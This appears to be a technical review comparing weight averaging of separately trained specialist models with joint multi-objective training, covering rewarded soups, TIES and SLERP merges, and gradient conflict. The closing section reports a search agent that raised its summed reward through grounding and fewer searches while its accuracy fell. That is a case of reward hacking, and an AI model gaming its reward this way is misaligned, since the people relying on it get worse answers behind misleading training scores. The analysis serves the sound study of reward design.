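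Joint training with a particular set of $\mu_i$ targets a single point on the front. Covering the trade-offs in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs with two rewards and 66 with three. But if the straight line between two specialists (networks that each trained on one reward) runs along the front, two runs are enough, because every $\lambda$ gives another point on it. This is true in the one-weight example from earlier. Its rewards peak at 0 and 1, and from any setting in between, a move in either direction lowers one of them, so the whole segment is the front and averaging can reach all of it.

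With more weights, the line can miss the front. Take two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$R_1 = -(x^2 + 9y^2), \qquad R_2 = -\big(9(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big).$$

Separate training gives $(x, y) = (0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, scores −2.5 on both rewards. Joint training with the rewards weighted equally gives $(0.9, 0.1)$, which scores −0.9 on both, and no averaging coefficient $\lambda$ can match that on both rewards. Each reward depends mainly on a different parameter, so joint training can set $x$ mostly to suit $R_2$ and $y$ mostly to suit $R_1$, while averaging always gives $x$ and $y$ the same value.

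Linear mode connectivity holds in this example because the averaged model scores −2.5 on each reward, which is better than −5, the mean of the two specialists' scores. So connectivity doesn't guarantee that an average lies on the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues treat that as a separate working hypothesis. For quadratic rewards, they prove a limit on how far the average can fall short of the front, but for real networks they had to compare averaging with direct training experimentally.

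### Rewarded soups against weighted rewards

The experiments date from 2023 and cover text, images and simulated walking. On each task, both methods used the same starting weights, training algorithm and settings, and differed only in the reward.

The summarization experiments used LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a much smaller set of added ones. One reward model scored summaries mainly for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Each front was scored by the area between it and a chosen ideal point, so a lower score is better. On news articles, joint training was about 8% ahead, at 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. On Reddit posts, averaging was ahead by less than 1%, at 1.176 against 1.186. In image captioning, where the rewards were two measures of word overlap with human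 captions, both methods scored 0.140.

Averaging clearly beat direct optimization on image generation, where the network had 2.2 billion parameters and the rewards were two models of aesthetic taste. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the second specialist even improved the first specialist's score on its own reward, so the first specialist had either stopped short of the maximum or fitted its training images too closely. Rame and colleagues used a fairly weak training method. They generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned on the rest, weighted by reward. This was the crudest direct optimization among the comparisons, which may partly explain why averaging did best here.

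Joint training did slightly better than averaging on a locomotion task, where one reward measured a simulated humanoid's speed and the other also penalized large movements. On locating objects in pictures, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects, neither joint training nor an equal-weight average of the separately trained models did much better than the starting network.

Whether these comparisons were fair on compute depends on how many trade-offs the developer wants to cover. For a single trade-off known in advance, averaging gets twice the training, because it needs two runs and joint training needs one. For the whole range of trade-offs, joint training needs more. Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preferences were spread evenly between the two rewards, and found that joint training needed many more than two runs before its best available network served them as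 well as averaging did. On several tasks they had enough compute for only one joint run, at equal weights, so the claim that averaging reaches the front rests on a single point of comparison for those tasks.

The main advantage of averaging was therefore that it needed only a fraction of the training runs. Its results came close to the jointly trained front and only occasionally went beyond it.

### Mixing data or merging models

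Developers also combine objectives by pooling training data. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared pooling data with merging models. They wanted to make Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, both safe and generally helpful in six languages. For joint training they used a mix with 15% safety data, and they trained each specialist model on only safety data or only general data.

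They ran the comparison once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then merged the specialists in four ways:

- The plain average uses one coefficient per model.
- SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.
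- TIES drops the smallest changes in each task vector, picks a sign for each weight by vote, and averages only the changes that have that sign.
- DARE-TIES deletes some changes at random before applying TIES.

Only the plain average is weight averaging in the strict sense. The table shows the percentage reduction in harmful answers relative to the starting model, and the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's.

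| Route | Harm reduction, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 15% safety data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| One run, only safety data | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Plain average | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mix on both scores, with SFT and with DPO. The plain average was more helpful than the mix but less safe. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing, but they searched for the best merging coefficients and compared the best results with a single fixed mix. That mix was a weak baseline, at least for DPO, where training on safety data alone beat it on both measures. A developer who searched data proportions as thoroughly would presumably not have chosen 15%. Compared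 with the safety-only DPO run, SLERP's win rate is 3 points higher but its harm reduction is 10 points lower, so neither is better on both measures.

They also used TIES to merge six models, each fine-tuned on one language. The merged model did better than one model fine-tuned on all six languages, by up to 6.6 points on harm and 3.8 on win rate. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models did better still. *Merge to Mix* (2025), which uses merged models to choose which datasets to fine-tune on together, also reports that merged models sometimes outperformed models fine-tuned on the mixture.

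### Code models at two sizes

Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, matched the two routes more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder models to write Python code and to describe it in English. The joint run shuffled the two datasets together and used the same settings as the specialists, which were each trained on one task. Every run made two passes over its data, so both routes processed about the same number of examples in total.

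They averaged eight benchmark scores and expressed each result as a percentage change from the specialists, each tested on its own task:

| Model | Joint training | Plain average | Best of four merging methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.26 | −7.19 | −7.11 (DARE) |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | −1.89 | −2.75 | −2.75 (plain average) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −2.57 | −4.51 | −2.08 (DELLA) |
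| DeepSeek, 7 billion | −0.17 | −2.35 | −0.01 (DARE) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that mixing data works better for small models and merging works better for larger ones. Joint training did win at the smaller size, but at 7 billion parameters merging won by only 0.49 and 0.16 points, and only with the best of four methods for each model. DELLA, which deletes part of each task vector and scales up the rest, was the best of the four for Qwen but the worst for DeepSeek. Across the two larger models, joint training lost 1.4% on average, while the best single merging method, DARE, which also deletes and rescales, lost 2.2%.

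The plain average scored lower than joint training in all four cases. The gap shrank with model size for Qwen, from 5.9 points to 1.9, but grew for DeepSeek, from 0.9 to 2.2, so it seems too early to draw a general rule about scale.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that merging causes less interference in larger models because they have room to keep the tasks apart. In the smaller models, training on either task changed the weights in similar ways, while in the larger ones the two sets of changes were much less correlated. Four models aren't enough to test this explanation properly.

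### Reinforcement learning in five domains

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) is the most informative comparison for reinforcement learning. All its models started from Qwen3-4B-Base and went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples. They then trained on verifiable rewards (from automatic checks such as unit tests or known answers) in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Five specialists, one per domain, trained for 400 steps each, and the joint model trained for 1,000 steps on the prompts from all five domains.

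The supervised model averaged 48.0 over nine benchmarks. The five specialists averaged 60.2 when each was scored only on the benchmarks in its own domain. The jointly trained model reached 61.2, and a TIES merge of the specialists reached 61.0. A plain average of the specialists' weights scored 53.7, so it gained less than half as much over the supervised model as joint training did.

The 61.6 listed under "Merging" in the paper's main comparison comes from distillation, which trains a student model further to imitate the specialists, not from combining weights. The relevant figures for averaging are those for TIES and the plain average.

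Merging also needed 57% more computing time to reach a tie, with about 15,800 GPU hours for the five specialists and about 10,100 for the joint run. (The paper reports that joint training used 58.3% of the hours, but that figure includes distillation.) When each specialist trained for just 200 steps, so that both routes had 1,000 steps in total, joint training scored 61.2 and merging scored 57.0.

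Joint training may have weakened an ability that these benchmarks don't measure. In a separate test, each model read its own reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it was good enough to support a correct answer. The supervised model scored 83.3 on average, the weight-merged model 82.3 and the jointly trained model 58.1. The largest gap was on instruction following, where the supervised model scored 72.3 and the joint model 27.5. Each model judged different reasoning, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and they all come from one wording of the prompt. But the gap is large, and none of the training rewards covered this skill.

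### A tie on 168 tasks

In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) tested the same question on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents (models that act through software) carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps and hidden tests check the results. The two objectives were the easiest tasks and the middle-difficulty tasks. One Qwen3-8B specialist trained on each, and a joint model trained on both. All three used the same LoRA recipe for about ten rounds. McClendon kept the round with the highest training reward, which was the fifth for each specialist and the ninth for the joint model, so the two specialists together used about as much training as the joint model.

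On 168 new tasks, the original model completed 11 and the two specialists completed 21 and 23. A TIES merge completed 24, a merge using the newer RAM+ method completed 26, and the joint model completed 27. McClendon found no significant difference between any of the trained models.

That is weak evidence that they are equally good. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed. Only these 27 tasks help to tell the two apart. The standard test for paired results would call a difference significant if the 27 tasks split 20 to 7 or more unevenly. That would be a lead of 13 tasks, when the joint model completed only 27 altogether. Put another way, the 95% interval for the joint model's advantage runs from about −5.5 to +6.7 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of 3 points reliably, with the same rate of disagreement,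 would take about 1,400 tasks. (A further 63 of the 168 tasks were at the hardest level, where no model completed more than one.)

AppWorld also gives partial credit, the fraction of a task's hidden tests that the agent passes. On this finer measure the joint model averaged 0.539, RAM+ 0.459 and TIES 0.446, and the joint model's lead over each was significant. McClendon warns, with good reason, against reading much into this, because the partial scores and the completion counts rank some models differently and each model comes from a single training run. But partial credit was also the reward in training, so the joint model scored higher on the quantity that both routes were meant to maximize.

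### Nearly perpendicular specialists

McClendon also measured the cosine of the angle between the two specialists' task vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It rose from 0.002 after the first round to about 0.10 by the ninth, an angle of about 84 degrees. Random adapters of the same shape gave a cosine below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from the same run gave about 0.8. So the specialists had learned something in common, though not much. Where both had changed a weight noticeably, the signs of their changes agreed 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

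This probably explains why the choice of merging method made so little difference. TIES uses signs to identify conflicting changes, but here the signs carried almost no information. It may also explain the lower partial scores. If two task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average goes only half as far in each specialist's direction as that specialist did. The merged agents' task-by-task partial-credit scores were closer to the mean of the two specialists' scores than to the better of them. However, the evidence comes from one pair of specialists, and McClendon notes other work that found substantial overlap in the most important directions despite a small overall cosine.

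### Diluted skills

The weakening grows with the number of specialists. If only one of $N$ specialists changes a weight, by an amount $\tau$, the average changes it by $\tau/N$. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, call this signal dilution. They examined three agents that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Training had changed only 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the long-memory agent. Nearly half of the weights changed in the long-memory agent were unchanged in the other two.

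Yuan and colleagues then added only these unshared changes back to the original model. This improved performance in the agent's own domain and did almost no harm elsewhere. When they shrank the same changes to a third of their size, as averaging three agents would, the gains fell sharply. Their merging method, RAM, therefore averages the changes that agents share and keeps the unshared ones at full size, or slightly enlarges them in the RAM+ version. The method had the best average score across 12 tasks and beat the original specialists on some of them.

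The RAM paper doesn't compare RAM with joint training, which it describes as impractical for agents because every task's environment and reward system must run at the same time. On AppWorld, RAM+ had few specialist-specific weight changes to use, since LoRA changes mostly the same weights in every specialist.

Dilution could explain why plain averaging scored poorly in *To Mix or To Merge*, where each of the five task vectors had a weight of only one fifth. Task arithmetic, which doesn't require the coefficients to sum to one, scored 60.2 with the same specialists. Joint training avoids dilution because it doesn't divide the learned weight changes by the number of tasks after training.

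### How the specialists were trained

Specialists trained by reinforcement learning seem to survive merging better than those trained on example answers. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, trained both kinds from Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, and merged them in pairs. With plain averaging, the reinforcement-learning specialists lost 17% of their performance and the SFT specialists 22%. With TIES the losses were 7.1% and 19%. (The SFT losses are probably larger. The five scores before merging average 65.1, not the 61.5 that the paper prints, which makes the losses about 26% and 23%.)

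Much of the remaining loss for reinforcement learning came from the logic puzzles, where the loss from plain averaging was 56%, compared with 2% to 6% on each of the other tasks. The advantage also held for two other reinforcement-learning algorithms and, with TIES, for models with 3 and 24 billion parameters.

Ren and colleagues give several reasons. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which are already likely under its current weights, so the updates are small. In mathematics, SFT moved the model 6.5 units from its starting weights, while reinforcement learning moved it 0.78. Reinforcement learning's updates also shrink as the model improves, because they depend on how much each answer's reward differs from the average. With a reward of 0 or 1, that difference averages 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.1 when it succeeds 95% of the time. SFT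 keeps changing the weights even for answers the model already gets right. They also argue that reinforcement learning's updates are less biased because it uses bad answers as well as good ones.

They also checked that the size of the weight changes didn't fully explain the harm from merging. Random changes as large as those from merging did little harm to either kind of specialist, but moving an SFT specialist towards one trained on another task hurt it noticeably. However, their experiments only measure how much performance specialists lose when merged, and include no jointly trained model.

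The best training time also depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on five domains. They saved each specialist at points from 25% to 500% of its optimal training time, as judged by loss on held-out data. Plain averaging worked best when the specialists had trained for 25% to 75% of that time, and the averages had lost 14 to 23 points by 500%. TIES worked best with specialists trained well past the optimum, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points over merging at the optimum.

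Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that overtraining adds quirks to each specialist along with real skill, and that TIES removes many of the quirks before averaging. They used a constant learning rate and LoRA on compressed models, either of which might have affected the result. Earlier work on other kinds of model found that overtraining the specialists worsened TIES's results too. But if stopping time matters this much, comparisons that stop each specialist at its individual best may put the plain average at a disadvantage.

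### Merging models that are already generalists

In practice, averaging can be combined with training on many tasks. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (Khalifa, Tan and colleagues, 2024) started with 16 checkpoints of a 104-billion-parameter model from separate runs at Cohere, many of them already trained on a broad range of tasks. An evolutionary search tried 50 sets of averaging coefficients and kept the set with the best benchmark scores. The resulting averages beat the best individual checkpoint by 1.0 point on instruction following and 4.4 points on multistep reasoning, and most of the 16 checkpoints contributed.

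This method adds averaging on top of joint training. The search also raised the benchmark scores directly, so it was a small optimization on the combined objective, with 16 adjustable numbers instead of 104 billion. Khalifa and colleagues didn't train another joint model with the same resources, so their result doesn't show whether averaging separately trained models beats joint training.

### The record

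| Comparison | Objectives | Were data and compute matched? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Completeness and accuracy of summaries | Same settings, two runs against several | Joint ahead on news, averaging barely ahead on Reddit |
| Same, captioning network | Two word-overlap scores | Same settings, two runs against several | Tie |
| Same, 2.2-billion image generator | Two aesthetic scores | Same settings, crude optimizer | Averaging ahead |
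| Same, simulated humanoid | Speed and caution | Same settings, two runs against one | Joint narrowly ahead |
| Aakanksha and colleagues, Aya 23 8B | Safety and helpfulness | No: searched coefficients against one fixed mix | SLERP ahead, plain average more helpful but less safe |
| Zhu and colleagues, 1.3 and 1.5 billion | Writing and describing code | Yes | Joint ahead |
| Same, 7 billion | Writing and describing code | Yes, but best of four merges | Best merge ahead by under 0.5 points, plain average behind |
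| *To Mix or To Merge*, Qwen3-4B | Five domains | Same prompts, 57% more GPU time for merging | TIES ties, plain average 7.4 points behind |
| Same, shorter specialist runs | Five domains | Same number of steps | Joint ahead by 4.2 points |
| McClendon, Qwen3-8B | Two difficulty levels | Roughly | No detectable difference in tasks completed, joint ahead on partial credit |

Joint training usually beat or tied merging when the two had similar budgets, so the general claim that direct optimization underperforms is false on this evidence. Merging's wins were mostly small, and in several of them it had an advantage such as extra training, searched coefficients or a choice among several methods. Plain averaging lost to joint training in every 2026 comparison that included it, on all four code models and in the five-domain experiment.

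The evidence does support the weaker claim that merging often comes close to joint training, and merging also lets a developer change the trade-off afterwards or combine models whose training data can't be pooled. Joint training did do worse than merging in a few cases, probably because of how the training went. But nearly all these experiments scored models on the rewards they had trained on, or on benchmarks for the same skills, so they can't show which method does better when the reward itself is wrong.

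## How can training on the combined objective lose?

No weight average can beat the true optimum of the combined objective on the training data. A jointly trained model can therefore lose to a weight average only if training did not reach that optimum, the model generalized worse to new data, or the comparison used a different objective from the one in training.

A better optimizer helps if training stopped before reaching the optimum, but if the model has already reached the optimum of the wrong objective, the fix is to change the objective.

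### Two losses and one weight

If a network has a single weight $x$ and two losses, $x^2$ and $4(x-1)^2$, training on each loss separately gives $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the average of those weights is 0.5. The sum of the losses is lowest at $x = 0.8$, where its slope, $2x + 8(x-1)$, is zero. The sum is 0.80 there and 1.25 at the average, so direct training wins.

Suppose the factor of 4 was a mistake, perhaps because the developer measured the second error in units half as large, and users care about both errors equally. The loss in deployment is then $x^2 + (x-1)^2$. Averaging gives a loss of 0.50 and direct training gives 0.68, so averaging does better.

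The average wins because multiplying a loss by 4 doesn't move its minimum, so each specialist ends up in the same place and the mistake doesn't change the average. (This is not quite true with a KL penalty, because a larger reward outweighs more of the penalty.) But a *correct* factor of 4 wouldn't change the average either. If users really give the second error $w$ times the weight of the first, the average does better only when $w$ is below about 1.86.

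### When averaging is exact

An appendix by Rame and colleagues works out the case of two quadratic rewards with any number of weights, assuming that both rewards curve along the same axes. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be their curvatures along axis $j$, and let the combined objective give them weights $1-\mu$ and $\mu$. Along that axis, the joint optimum lies a fraction

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\mu b_j}{(1-\mu)a_j + \mu b_j}$$

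of the way from the first specialist to the second. With curvatures in the ratio 1 to 4 and equal weights, this gives the 0.8 found above.

An average has to use one $\lambda$ for every axis. If the curvatures match, every $\lambda_j$ equals $\mu$, and averaging with $\lambda = \mu$ is exact. If one reward is four times as curved as the other along every axis, the $\lambda_j$ are still all the same, so averaging with a tuned $\lambda$ is exact. The average falls short of the optimum when the ratio of the curvatures differs between axes.

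Rame and colleagues bound the shortfall. With equal weights, and specialists that each lose the same amount $D$ on the other's reward, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{D}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ is the largest ratio between the two curvatures on any axis. In the earlier example with two weights, $M = 9$ and $D = 10$, so the bound is 1.6. That is exactly the gap between the average's score of −2.5 and the joint optimum's −0.9. However large $M$ gets, the shortfall can't exceed a quarter of $D$.

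All of this assumes that joint training gets to its optimum, which real training may not do.

### Conflicting gradients

Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. Conflict alone isn't a sign of failure, though it is a popular explanation for poor joint training. In the example, the slopes of the two losses at $x = 0.8$ are 1.6 and −1.6. They are equal and opposite because $x = 0.8$ is the best compromise, where a small further reduction in one loss raises the other by as much.

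The more careful version of the argument needs two conditions besides conflicting gradients. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) recounts the "tragic triad" that Yu and colleagues had blamed for slow training on several tasks: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the combined loss curves sharply in the direction of the step. The larger gradient then mostly sets the direction, and the curvature makes the step less useful than one would expect from the gradient.

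Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad, removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes another task's. It would do badly on the one-weight example, because the two slopes are opposed everywhere between 0 and 1, so PCGrad would remove both and stop. If it started to the left of 0 and took small steps, it would stop just past 0, where the combined loss is about 4. Kurin and colleagues prove that, with two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed.

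Studies of language models have found that the terms of a single reinforcement-learning objective can conflict. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, compared the gradients of the reward term and the KL penalty while training an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The two gradients persistently pointed in opposing directions in the middle and deep feed-forward layers.

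Their method removes part of the reward gradient that opposes the penalty, and removes more of it when the gradient is noisy. It beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 2.7 points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, on each of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. This doesn't show that GRPO failed to optimize its objective, because the method in effect optimizes a different one. In the layers it modifies, the update as they write it contains only a trimmed reward gradient, with no pull back towards the reference model.

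Rame and colleagues found that averaging did better against joint training when the rewards conflicted less, so conflict is probably not the main reason joint training loses. In image captioning, averaging did best against joint training when the two rewards were similar measures of word overlap. It lost when one of them was METEOR, and training on METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, averaging also did worse when they included a reward that was inversely related to image quality.

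### Rewards on different scales

GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a developer adds several rewards together before computing the advantage, the reward that varies most has the most influence.

If two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 are added together, the advantage has a correlation of 0.995 with the first and about 0.1 with the second, so the second has almost no effect on training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. This helps if the difference in scale was accidental. But if the second reward varied little because all the responses were about equally good, normalizing it inflates differences that hardly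 matter.

Adding rewards before normalizing them also loses information, as *GDPO* (2026) points out. Suppose each prompt gets two responses, and the rewards are two pass-or-fail tests. On one prompt, the better response passes one test and the worse response passes neither, so the totals are 1 and 0. On another, the better response passes both, so the totals are 2 and 0. After normalization, the advantages are 1 and −1 either way, so passing two tests counts no more than passing one. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding would give the better response an advantage of 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second.

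*GDPO* normalizes each reward separately, then rescales the total across the whole batch. In an experiment on calling software tools, it converged better than ordinary GRPO on both rewards, one for correct format and one for correct calls. Direct optimization with GRPO had therefore left both rewards lower than they could have been, and a better training signal improved them without any averaging of weights.

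Gradients can also differ in size between tasks for reasons other than reward scale. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. On three collections of mathematics problems, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others, making its gradients up to 5.7 times as long. In a mix of four quite different tasks, the squared gradients for code were up to 15 times those for mathematics. Neither advantages, success rates, nor the lengths of prompts and responses explained these differences.

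To test whether a large gradient means that a task has more to gain, Wu and colleagues sampled the large-gradient tasks more often. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by as much as 3.7 points.

The imbalance can keep training from reaching the optimum of the combined objective, even though it doesn't move that optimum, because every task shares one learning rate and a limited number of steps. A rate low enough for arithmetic to train stably may be too low for the other tasks to finish training in those steps. Wu and colleagues didn't train a corrected version, so how much this lowers accuracy is still unknown.

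### Rewards learned at different speeds

Arithmetic also stopped improving early. After the halfway point it gained less than the other mathematics tasks, yet it still had the largest gradients.

Separate normalization can produce a similar problem. An appendix to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that within a group, the mean squared advantage from one reward is always 1 if the reward varies and 0 if it doesn't. A format reward that 15 of 16 responses earn therefore has as much influence as a correctness reward that 8 of 16 earn. Nearly all of that influence falls on the one response with the wrong format, whose advantage is about −3.9. The paper's method adds a factor to each reward's weight to shift training towards rewards the model hasn't yet mastered.

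Training separate specialists avoids the problem, since each can have its own learning rate and stopping time. The developer could stop the arithmetic specialist early and keep training the others. But averaging then shrinks what each specialist learned, so the merged model may lose the gain made in training.

### How good is a well-tuned sum?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed many methods like PCGrad, usually reporting experiments in which the new method beat training on the plain sum of the losses. Two papers from 2022 argue that training on the plain sum was poorly set up in those experiments.

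Kurin and colleagues tested PCGrad and several rivals on image tasks and simulated robot-arm tasks. None of the methods consistently beat the plain sum once it had standard regularization, such as weight decay and early stopping. They were also slower. Training on 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Earlier work had put PCGrad well ahead on the robot tasks, but Kurin and colleagues believe the plain sum did badly there because nobody had normalized the rewards. This suggests that the problem was the scale of the rewards more than conflict between tasks.

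The most useful experiment for this question used a dataset of faces with 40 attributes to predict. Without regularization, training on the plain sum quickly brought the training loss on every task close to its minimum, so the problem was overfitting rather than poor optimization. The specialized methods overfitted later, apparently because they optimized the sum less thoroughly. Stopping training on the plain sum early was enough to match their results.

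Averaging might sometimes win for the same reason. Rame and colleagues suggest that when their averages beat joint training, the extra gain came from averaging's regularizing effect, which reduces variance. If so, a developer could get much of that gain by averaging several *joint* runs. Comparing one joint run with an average of specialists doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training on separate objectives.

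Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained small translation models from English into two languages at a time. They traced the plain sum's trade-off curve by giving one language between 10% and 90% of the weight. With French and Chinese, the results of every specialized method fell on that curve. Making the model bigger moved the whole curve and took no more time than the specialized methods did.

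French and Romanian behaved differently because there were 67 times as many French examples. The training losses still showed a trade-off, but on test data a single weighting, close to 0.3 and 0.7, was best for both languages, and equal weights generalized worse. So a developer who cares equally about two tasks may do better by training on an unequally weighted sum. Comparing another method against a single equal-weight joint run can also make that method look better than it is.

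Xin and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on the learning rate. They simulated researchers who try only three rates, each ten times the previous one. The choice of those three rates changed the final score 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did. Repeating a comparison with several seeds therefore doesn't make up for a badly tuned baseline.

These experiments were mostly supervised and used models that are tiny by current standards. The *GDPO* result also suggests that the usual way of summing rewards in GRPO has a flaw worth fixing. Still, a single joint run with default settings is weak evidence that joint training can't do better.

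### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

If the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front is the optimum for some choice of weights, as Xin and colleagues note. Without convexity, some points on the front may not be optimal for any weights. Suppose a developer can obtain only three models, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. All three are on the front, since none dominates another. With weights $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, their combined scores are $\mu$, $1-\mu$ and 0.4. Either $\mu$ or $1-\mu$ is at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the balanced model.

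Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show that this happens in a neural network with linear units, one shared hidden layer and a separate output for each task. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can. The front is then a single point, and training with any weighting reaches it.

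With fewer units, the tasks compete. For the narrowest networks, the attainable scores for $k$ tasks form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and the places where these surfaces meet can contain Pareto-optimal points that optimizing a weighted sum cannot reach, whatever the weights. In an example with three tasks and one hidden unit, weighted sums miss the point that balances all three. Hu and colleagues also found, on a real dataset, that specialized methods could reach balanced solutions that weighted sums had missed.

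The limitation is probably less serious for language models trained on rewards. A developer who tossed a coin before each response to choose between the (1, 0) and (0, 1) models would score 0.5 on both rewards on average, which beats the balanced model. (Hu and colleagues also propose randomization as a remedy.) A policy is a distribution over responses, so one sufficiently flexible policy could produce the same mix of responses.

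Weight averaging also fails to find the balanced models that weighted sums miss in this example. If the (1, 0) and (0, 1) models are linearly mode connected, their midpoint scores at least 0.5 on each reward, so its score on an equally weighted sum is at least as high as either specialist's.

### An agent with five rewards

The causes so far concern how well training optimizes or generalizes. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the sum itself was the problem. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a collection of text. Its reward added up five terms:

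$$r = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}.$$

F1 measured how well the answer's words overlapped with the correct answer, and grounding measured how much of the answer's wording came from the retrieved passages. The penalties were for making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed commands.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent searched roughly once per question. Verma writes that the reward kept rising after step 1,302 while accuracy fell. But the book's own timeline shows the two diverging earlier, and the training score collapsing at step 1,302, when responses hit the length limit. Verma doubled the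 limit, and the score collapsed again at step 1,416.

Up to step 1,000, then, the optimizer was doing its job, and the sum was going up. The agent could earn each term independently, so it could make up for a worse answer with better grounding and fewer searches. To see how, suppose grounding has a weight of 0.3 and each search costs 0.1, and compare two made-up responses:

| Response | F1 | Grounding | Searches | Summed reward | Gated reward |
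|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Quick | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The quick response gets the higher total, although its answer is worse. Changing the weights would reverse this ranking, but as long as the terms are independent, some other combination of good behaviour and a bad answer can still score higher.

Verma's fix, used for the last column, was to multiply the four behavioural terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

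$$r = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\,\sigma(\text{F1}) \times (\text{the other four terms}).$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one. A wrong answer no longer gets any reward for grounding, but it also avoids the penalties, so it scores the same after twenty searches as after one. On tasks where nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays at 0 and the agent learns nothing from the behavioural terms, as Verma warns.

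Verma credits the gate with ending the reward hacking, but in a later test, an agent trained on the ungated sum didn't collapse, though it did worse than the gated one. The successful recipe also included Clip-Cov, which restricts updates on tokens where the model is becoming too certain, and this may explain the stability. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because two evaluations of the gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't reconciled them.

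Verma also tried normalizing the terms separately, much as *GDPO* does. None of the four variants beat the gated reward, though one crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma's explanation is that the terms were correlated, so their separate signals partly cancelled.

Averaging five specialists seems unlikely to have worked better, though nobody tried it. An agent that never searches gets a perfect score on cost, redundancy and invalid actions, so three of the specialists could learn never to search. The grounding specialist could copy a retrieved passage whether or not it answered the question. Only the F1 specialist would have to get answers right, and an equal average would give it one fifth of the weight.

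Even that specialist might have been a poor ingredient for averaging. When Verma trained an agent on F1 alone, it searched excessively and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Joint training was more stable in this respect. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards, and the extra terms in the combined objective kept the rewards different when the F1 scores were the same.

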